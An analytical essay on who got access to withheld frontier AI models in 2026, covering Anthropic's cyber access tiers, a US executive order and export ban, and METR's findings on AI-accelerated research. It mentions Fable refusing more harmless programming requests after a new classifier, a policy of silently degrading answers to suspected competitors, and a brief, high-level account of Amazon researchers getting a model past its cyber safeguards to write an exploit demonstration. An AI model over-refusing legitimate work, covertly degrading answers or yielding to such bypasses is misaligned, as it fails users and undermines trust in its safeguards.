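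The timing seems odd because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release. One explanation is that the hard part was telling defenders from attackers, and the public models' safeguards mostly don't make that distinction. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes these safeguards as conservative ones "that block most cyber work". Customers can still ask Fable to review code or find flaws in source code they own.

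In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted teams fewer restrictions on its less powerful models. The new programme has three tiers, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains:

- **Defense Access** covers tasks such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware. Businesses, universities, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within days.
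- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals can't apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks and is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

The tiers greatly affect what a model will do. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations to try five times each. The public safeguards stopped it at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. With Defense Access it completed four attempts, and with Red Team Access it completed 34 and was never blocked.

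On the ladder of rights, Fable's release returned the first rung to the public and left the others where they were.

| Right | Public, April 2026 | Public, with Fable | Vetted users, with Mythos | Anthropic throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use with safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use without them | No | No | Partly: fewer cyber blocks | Yes |
| Alter or retrain | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cut others off | No | No | No | Yes |

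Use with safeguards is worth a lot. Between April and June, a chemist or an accountant had no access to Mythos Preview because of a cyber ability that neither needed. With Fable, they lost little beyond the cyber work. But Anthropic could still change what "use with safeguards" meant. It had a policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a customer seemed to be using it to train a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Blocking cyberattacks protects the public, but secretly hindering competitors is harder to defend on the same grounds.

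### OpenAI's version

OpenAI was not one of Glasswing's launch partners, though Willison thought in April that it should join. He noted that GPT-5.4, already on sale, had a strong reputation for finding flaws and that OpenAI would soon have stronger models.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities.

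Both companies had therefore arrived at much the same arrangement, in which the public gets a general-purpose model without most of its cyber skills and approved defenders get more of those skills. They differed mainly in how they started. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld the entire model from the public for at least eight weeks because of one dangerous ability, whereas OpenAI planned to withhold little more than that ability. Each company had its unrestricted model before anyone else did.

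### Who got protected first

The case for Glasswing is that defenders needed time. Willison, who didn't get access himself, argued that giving trusted teams a head start was "a reasonable trade-off". Open-source maintainers had already reported receiving large numbers of AI-written bug reports, many of them good. If Mythos Preview had been public in April, attackers could have searched the same programs for bugs at the same time as defenders.

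One objection is that a private company decided whose software to check first and mostly chose large American companies. The launch list partly supports this objection, but it also helps explain the choice.

| Launch partners | What they maintain | Who benefits from a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google, Microsoft, Linux Foundation | Operating systems, browsers and other basic software | Almost anyone who installs the update |
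| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Its customers, and people who use their services |
| Broadcom, Cisco, Nvidia | Chips, network equipment and the software that runs on them | Owners of the equipment |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Security products | Mostly paying customers |
| JPMorganChase | Its own banking systems | The bank and its customers |

A small clinic gains more from a repair to Windows than it would from access to Mythos Preview, since it probably has nobody who could use the model. For the first row of the table, picking the biggest organisations was a sensible way to protect everyone else, but the case is weaker for the lower rows. Repairs to JPMorganChase's systems do nothing for a rival bank, and a security company with early access may learn things that help it win customers from smaller competitors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested in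 Anthropic or agreed to do so, which gives Anthropic a reason to favour them, though it doesn't make them bad choices.

The first group was also narrow geographically, with all eleven launch partners headquartered in the United States. The Greek newspaper Rizospastis complained in *Ανησυχίες για το μοντέλο Mythos* that no European company was among the testers. The June expansion partly addressed this, but Anthropic's focus on attacks that could affect 100 million people still favoured organisations with a very wide reach. Smaller security firms and individual researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until the October programme.

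The results give the defence some support. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners.

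Fixing the flaws has been slower than finding them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the figures come from 33 partner organisations and that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, although a single patch can fix several. Anthropic had written in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part. A head start of a few months was therefore useful but far too short to repair all the flaws, and those that remain are a reason to keep the public version's cyber safeguards.

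Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a broader criticism in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and on what. He calls this a "permissioned frontier". He writes that the problem with the policy on customers who trained competing systems was less the decision itself than Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

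Konwinski doesn't mention Glasswing, and his argument is more about research than about protection from hackers. The partner list supports his argument, since it included no universities at launch. Any university that joined would still have been limited to cybersecurity work. The October programme admits universities, but only for security work. Researchers can use Fable for other subjects when its safeguards allow it, but they can't retrain it or study its weights.

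His remedy is a well-funded research commons with its own computing power and access to state-of-the-art models, though he concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets. It would give independent researchers somewhere to work but would not settle who should have been allowed to use Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic addressed that question more directly when it suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually be the best home for this kind of work.

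By choosing the partners, Anthropic also controlled something governments wanted, which gave it influence with them even though it had not sold the model to the public. British and EU officials sought talks with the company about the model, and Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* describes closed-door briefings for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the article, the model was also likely to help Anthropic repair its relations with the Trump administration, even while the company was suing the Pentagon.

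### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later presented the delay as a sacrifice. On 21 October he replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote of holding Mythos models back from February to June: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

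Whether this is right depends on what "lead" means. Anthropic gave up part of its lead in products, because it had a better model than it was selling and competitors had time to catch up before customers could compare that model with theirs. It did not give up its lead in research in the same way, because its staff used Mythos Preview from 24 February, and for months competitors couldn't use it for their own AI work.

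At least 14 weeks passed between the start of internal use and the public release. If the model made Anthropic's research 1.5 times as fast, a figure below the company's twofold ceiling, those weeks produced roughly as much progress as 21 weeks of unassisted work. Some of that gain would have come from older models anyway, and Anthropic would have used Mythos Preview itself even if it had released the model at once. Withholding it gave Anthropic the added advantage that competitors couldn't use it too.

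Anthropic's accounts don't show whether it would have earned more by releasing the model earlier. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, which examines the company's stock market filing. Revenue grew quickly while the model was off the market, but it might have grown faster with a release. Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when Fable was available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to problems with Fable's data-retention rules and partly to the unpopularity of several Opus models. The slowdown might mean that an earlier release would have earned less than Amodei implies, though the government's suspension in June makes the comparison unreliable.

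Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, research was the most valuable use of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic never gave up that use.

There is also some doubt about how large the lead was. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's own capability scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Mythos Preview had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether this comparison means much, though Mowshowitz thinks it does. If the lead was narrow, Anthropic would have given up less by limiting access to the model.

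Amodei's claim would be more convincing if Anthropic published the orders it turned away, or if competitors turned out to have reached the same level by June. Anthropic itself expected in June that many other companies would need another six to twelve months to get there. The claim would be less convincing if the company's records showed that it had used Mythos Preview that spring for a large share of the work on the model's successor.

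## Government control over who gets access, June–October 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic largely decided who could use its withheld models. The US government then arranged to see powerful new models before other outsiders did and to help choose who would get them next. It also temporarily barred foreigners, including those who worked at Anthropic, from the company's two newest models.

### The executive order of 2 June

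The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until officials saw what Claude Mythos Preview could do. By early May they were weighing an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos Preview's abilities. That month, large technology companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release. The agreements did not let officials block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews might affect how and when a model reached the public.

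President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get it next.

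Under the order, the early access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". News reports differ on this timing, and Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* places the 30 days before public release. The public usually gets the model after the partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

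If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then have exclusive access for another 60, the public waits three months. The developer's staff can use the model throughout, because the order has no rule about internal use. The review might add no delay if the developer gives officials access while it is still running its own tests.

The order does not authorise the government to require a licence to develop or release a model. Some of it would widen access by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

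### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

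Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not forbidden to use them.

Anthropic later learned more about the reason. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

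The government's worry was reasonable because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. If someone defeated Fable's safeguards completely, anyone with an account could have the cyber abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved defenders. Officials were concerned that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse them. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials who hear of a new bypass may not know at first how much it unlocks, and suspending access gives them time to find out.

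This bypass seems to have given users very little new capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The added danger was close to zero by the marginal-risk test that researchers had proposed for open models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, though it says CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

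Some security experts thought the ban made people less safe. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* reports that Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people for reporting security flaws, called the ban harmful to defenders. The bypass was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which defenders do every day. The ban took that help away, while attackers could still use the other models that found the same flaws.

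### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which usually covers things that companies send abroad. His letter was an "is informed" notice, a confidential way to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of the law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

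Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the legal case for Lutnick's order. One regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreigners. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither settles whether letting someone use a model is an export.

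Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This is known as a "deemed export". But someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service that these rules do not cover.

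The government could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of this. The Harvard essay answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude a program's object code, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. It argues that using a model likewise shouldn't count as an export just because distillation is possible.

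In a letter of 18 June from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the legal requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

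The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the legal question open, much as easing its encryption controls did in 2000.

### Anthropic's foreign employees

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) specifies that the ban covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". A British researcher in San Francisco without permanent residency, who had used Mythos 5 to write training code that Friday morning, would have had to stop by evening, while an American colleague could legally continue.

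This was a much stronger intervention than the state laws on internal use, which mostly require companies to write reports. It showed that a government could, within hours, stop people inside a company from using the company's own model.

Export law might apply more easily to a developer's foreign researchers than to its foreign customers. Some employees work directly with the weights, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably releases technology. Company frameworks, by contrast, tend to restrict customers before employees.

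Even so, the order was badly suited to limiting a developer's lead. It restricted access by nationality, regardless of what people used the model for. American staff could have used Mythos 5 to automate as much of Anthropic's research as they liked. Foreign staff also regained access before the public did.

| Holder | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's American staff | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
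| Anthropic's foreign staff | Allowed | Barred | Mythos 5 | Allowed |
| Partner organisations | Mythos 5, for a few | Neither model | Mythos 5, for approved US organisations | Mythos 5, with talks on admitting more partners |
| General public | Fable 5 | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |

Lutnick allowed the partial return in a letter dated 26 June. Organisations listed in an annex could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that more than 100 American institutions had been approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

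Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

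Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As a side effect, Fable now refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On the same day that approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners. It had planned a wider release but narrowed it at the government's request. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

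OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were participating. Some news reports went further and called the partners government-approved. OpenAI objected to the arrangement because it thought it kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. It did not want the process to become the "long-term default", but went along with it as the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

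OpenAI agreed without an export order forcing it to. But it decided two weeks after the government had effectively taken a competitor's best models off the market, so a request would have put some pressure on the company.

The preview also limited access more than OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, had not reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and its framework allows the release of models below that threshold with adequate safeguards. The extra restriction came from the government and applied to outsiders, so OpenAI's staff could keep using the model while ordinary customers waited.

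### Who chooses the partners?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, reportedly needed government approval. Quartz (2026) added that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would make the decisions centrally.

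The White House responded that participation was voluntary. That doesn't fully contradict the report, because a company could join freely and then find that officials expected to approve its partners. The executive order provides for developers and officials to select partners together, but doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

The government kept the rules secret, so it is hard to judge how this worked in practice. On 4 August, officials showed a draft of the voluntary framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. They finalised the framework that month. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

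Secrecy is easier to justify for the cyber tests than for the access rules. Publishing the tests might help a developer train a model to appear less capable than it is, but a hospital that wants to use a model needs to know how to apply. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and outsiders did not understand how to get it.

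Large developers could also prepare for rules that smaller ones had never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published.

By October the government seemed to have less say in choosing Anthropic's users than CNBC had suggested. Anthropic reviewed applicants for its least restricted tier with the government, but said it ran the other two tiers itself.

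Federal policy had also shifted towards self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary agreement. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. These measures cover models during training as well as after release, so they reach further into a company's operations than the June order did, but they don't determine who may use a model. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

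At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What the government gains

Early access lets officials find out what a model can do before foreign governments or criminals can use it. Besides the model itself, Anthropic has promised to provide staff to work alongside government testers, substantial computing power for government testing and research, and its reports on threats before it publishes them.

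The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and a month of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown flaws could help it do both. The executive order requires appropriate limits on how the government uses these models, but outsiders can't check those limits while the framework is secret.

The government can also get special versions of models. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Anthropic said they handled classified material better and refused less often when working with it. On the ladder of rights, this gives the agencies some use without the ordinary safeguards, but not the right to retrain the model, and Anthropic can still set terms for its use.

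Those terms led to a dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and talks about classified use broke down. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes as a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The company sued, and the government made deals with Anthropic's competitors.

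Then Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by the end of April, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the government's designation of the company and use the new model. The government could cut off Anthropic's federal business, but it couldn't build an equivalent model, and blacklisting the company had kept federal agencies from using the best cyber tool available.

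This advantage depended on having a model that nobody else could supply. Once OpenAI had a comparable one, the government could be tougher with Anthropic, and it was in June. A government would find it much harder to discipline a company with a long lead over its competitors.

### Other countries

Foreign governments also had some access. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, helped examine Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But Anthropic mentioned no exception for allies when it described the June order, so the institute's access depended on Washington as well as on Anthropic. Britain had been in a similar position in 1946, when Congress cut it off from the nuclear research it had contributed to.

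Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to the news site The State of AI. Leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed "tech sovereignty", though Axios' *AI+ Government* observed that they also knew they could not rely only on domestic models.

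The Stimson Center argued on 29 June that countries at risk of being cut off from American AI might turn away from it, most likely towards Chinese models. An open-weight model would protect a foreign ministry from such a cutoff, though it may be less capable. So far the evidence for this shift is mainly statements by politicians. A 19-day interruption may not be enough to make a bank or hospital rebuild its systems around a weaker model, but it is a good reason to keep a second model ready.

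The Stimson Center also thinks restricting access distracts governments from repairing vulnerable systems. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but expects comparable models to spread anyway. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main civilian cybersecurity agency, which the June order directed to help hospitals and utilities defend themselves.

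### Companies, the state and everyone else

Some power moved from companies to the government. In April, Anthropic could choose its own partners for Mythos Preview. In July, it was still coordinating with officials over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, and it knew that Lutnick could bring back the controls. OpenAI had changed a product launch at the government's request. Neither company wanted these restrictions, so it is unlikely that either engineered them to keep competitors out.

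The developers kept the weights, the right to retrain their models and almost all of their internal use. The government mostly gained the power to block other people's access. The executive order does not let the government compel a company to give access to a university, a smaller competitor or an allied government that the company has turned down. An outsider may therefore need approval from both the company and the government, where the company's approval used to be enough, and has no clear way to appeal a refusal by either.

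Both the companies and the government gained power over everyone else, although the companies lost some of their independence. A government would spread power more widely if it ordered companies to admit more users, or restricted their own use until others had access. The measures of June and July did little of either. OpenAI would have preferred to sell GPT-5.6 immediately, but during the preview its own researchers could use the model while most outside researchers couldn't.

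## How large the lead from withheld models is, and how long it lasts

A developer's advantage from using a withheld model depends on how much better the model is than any available to outsiders, and on how soon outsiders get one as good. Both are hard to judge from outside because companies rarely publish scores for unannounced models.

The best evidence concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026. There is less evidence on OpenAI. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which relays Mills's reporting, describes the unreleased models at both companies as far more capable than the public ones, but that description comes from unnamed insiders and is hard to quantify.

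### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw staff surveys, counts of code, and records of spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

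METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

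METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, AI accounts for 12 of the extra 15, and the company would gain 18 points a year without it.

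Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

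The 1.9 figure could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. But METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks was already speeding up progress further.

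Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from a report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would also show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding the explanation also protects Anthropic's lead.

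METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's staff disagreed somewhat about how to interpret the data. The doubling is therefore a judgement by well-informed outsiders, and the public cannot check most of their reasons for it.

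### Converting points to months

METR's chart includes both internal and public models, so it can show the gap between them. Jacob Brinton, who has proposed tying a developer's use of its own models to their public release, calculated from the chart that the gap averaged about 5 points between late February and late September 2026.

Points mean little by themselves, but dividing them by the rate of progress turns them into time:

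months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

When progress is 15 points a year, close to Anthropic's rate before the acceleration, a 5-point gap equals a lag of four months. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points.

| Gap | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| 8 points | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
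| 10 points | 8 months | 4 months |

The column to use depends on who is trying to close the gap. At the current speed METR estimates for it, Anthropic gains 5 points in about two months, while a competitor still improving at the old rate would need about four.

The gap was probably larger than average at the start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, estimates that the model scored 161 on Anthropic's index and Opus 4.6 scored 153, a jump of 8 points. Both scores were read by eye from a chart Anthropic published. If each reading is off by up to one point, the true jump could be anywhere from 6 to 10.

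The "eight months" in the title comes from a different calculation. Anthropic had estimated how much faster its scores were rising after a chosen breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. With the breakpoint one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth was only 1.86 times as fast. An estimate that depends this much on the placement of one model isn't a reliable guide to the trend. Todd made a similar point at the time in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, arguing that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused its result. METR's later finding, which covers a whole year and several more models, is much better evidence of a lasting change.

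The two months in that calculation also run from one announcement to the next, from 5 February to 7 April. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so the company's researchers may have had much of the improvement in under three weeks.

### A gap that opens and closes

The gap averages 5 points, but it widens when the company gets a new model internally and narrows when the public gets a better one. In April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which fell on the older, slower trend of 15.7 points a year. That would have put it about 3 points above Opus 4.6 and 5 below Mythos Preview. The public got a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, in June, though the government's order made it unavailable for some weeks.

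The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three later models that METR examined under code names. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report, so Anthropic had held Model 2 for at least three months and trained two successors by then.

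A company may keep each model to itself for only a few months and still always be ahead of its customers, because it has a newer model by the time it releases the old one. A particular model's release date is therefore a poor guide to when the company's lead will end.

Some of the 5 points would exist even if no model were withheld, because a developer always has a new model for a while before it can sell it. The figure also comes from a chart that covers only Anthropic's models. If a competitor sells a better model than Anthropic's best public one, the public is less far behind than the chart shows. Anthropic also calculates the scores partly from internal benchmarks that it may have optimised for.

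### Is the lead compounding?

A lead compounds if the leading model speeds up its developer's work on the next model more than competitors' models speed up theirs. There are now many figures on how much the leading model speeds up its developer's work, most of them from Anthropic.

| Period (2026) | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude "leads" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
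| April | Staff about 4 times as productive with Mythos Preview | Opt-in staff poll |
| April–June | 8 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021–2024 | Company count |
| August | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| August | Research significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast | Company risk report |
| September | Progress at least 1.5 times as fast | System card for Opus 5.5 |
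| October | Staff about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model | Informal staff polls |
| November | Progress about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, using company data |

The shares of research that Claude leads come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads" research. Its share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates this rise to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If Claude leads the quarter of projects that were easiest to hand over, progress may still depend on the rest. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs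 that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the increase would mean if each line were as good and as concise as before. All the standard economic models he tried showed a researcher's total output more than doubling. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends on his assumption about the code, which would be wrong if agents write longer code than people do.

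Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not show how fast progress is, because experiments need chips as well as people. Anthropic calculated that staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive to double the rate of progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a fourfold increase in productivity would be enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast.

One way to compare them is to assume that the speed of progress *S* depends on staff productivity *U* as

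*S* = *U*ᵃ

where a smaller *a* means that other things, such as computing power, hold progress back more. Anthropic's estimate implies an *a* of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. With staff 12 times as productive, progress would be 1.6 times as fast on the first estimate and 2.7 times on the second. METR's figure of 1.9 falls between them. That is mildly reassuring, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

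The same formula gives a rough estimate of what the newest withheld model adds. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had reported about half as large a gain. Doubling *U* makes progress 14% faster on Anthropic's estimate and 32% faster on Greenblatt's. So a rival with a model as good as Mythos 5 might have been able to get most of Anthropic's acceleration, and the newest model would add a smaller but still useful amount.

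### Anthropic's own findings and METR's reviews

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress, and the company has reported in its system cards that it found no sustained doubling. METR has repeatedly criticised the evidence behind such findings.

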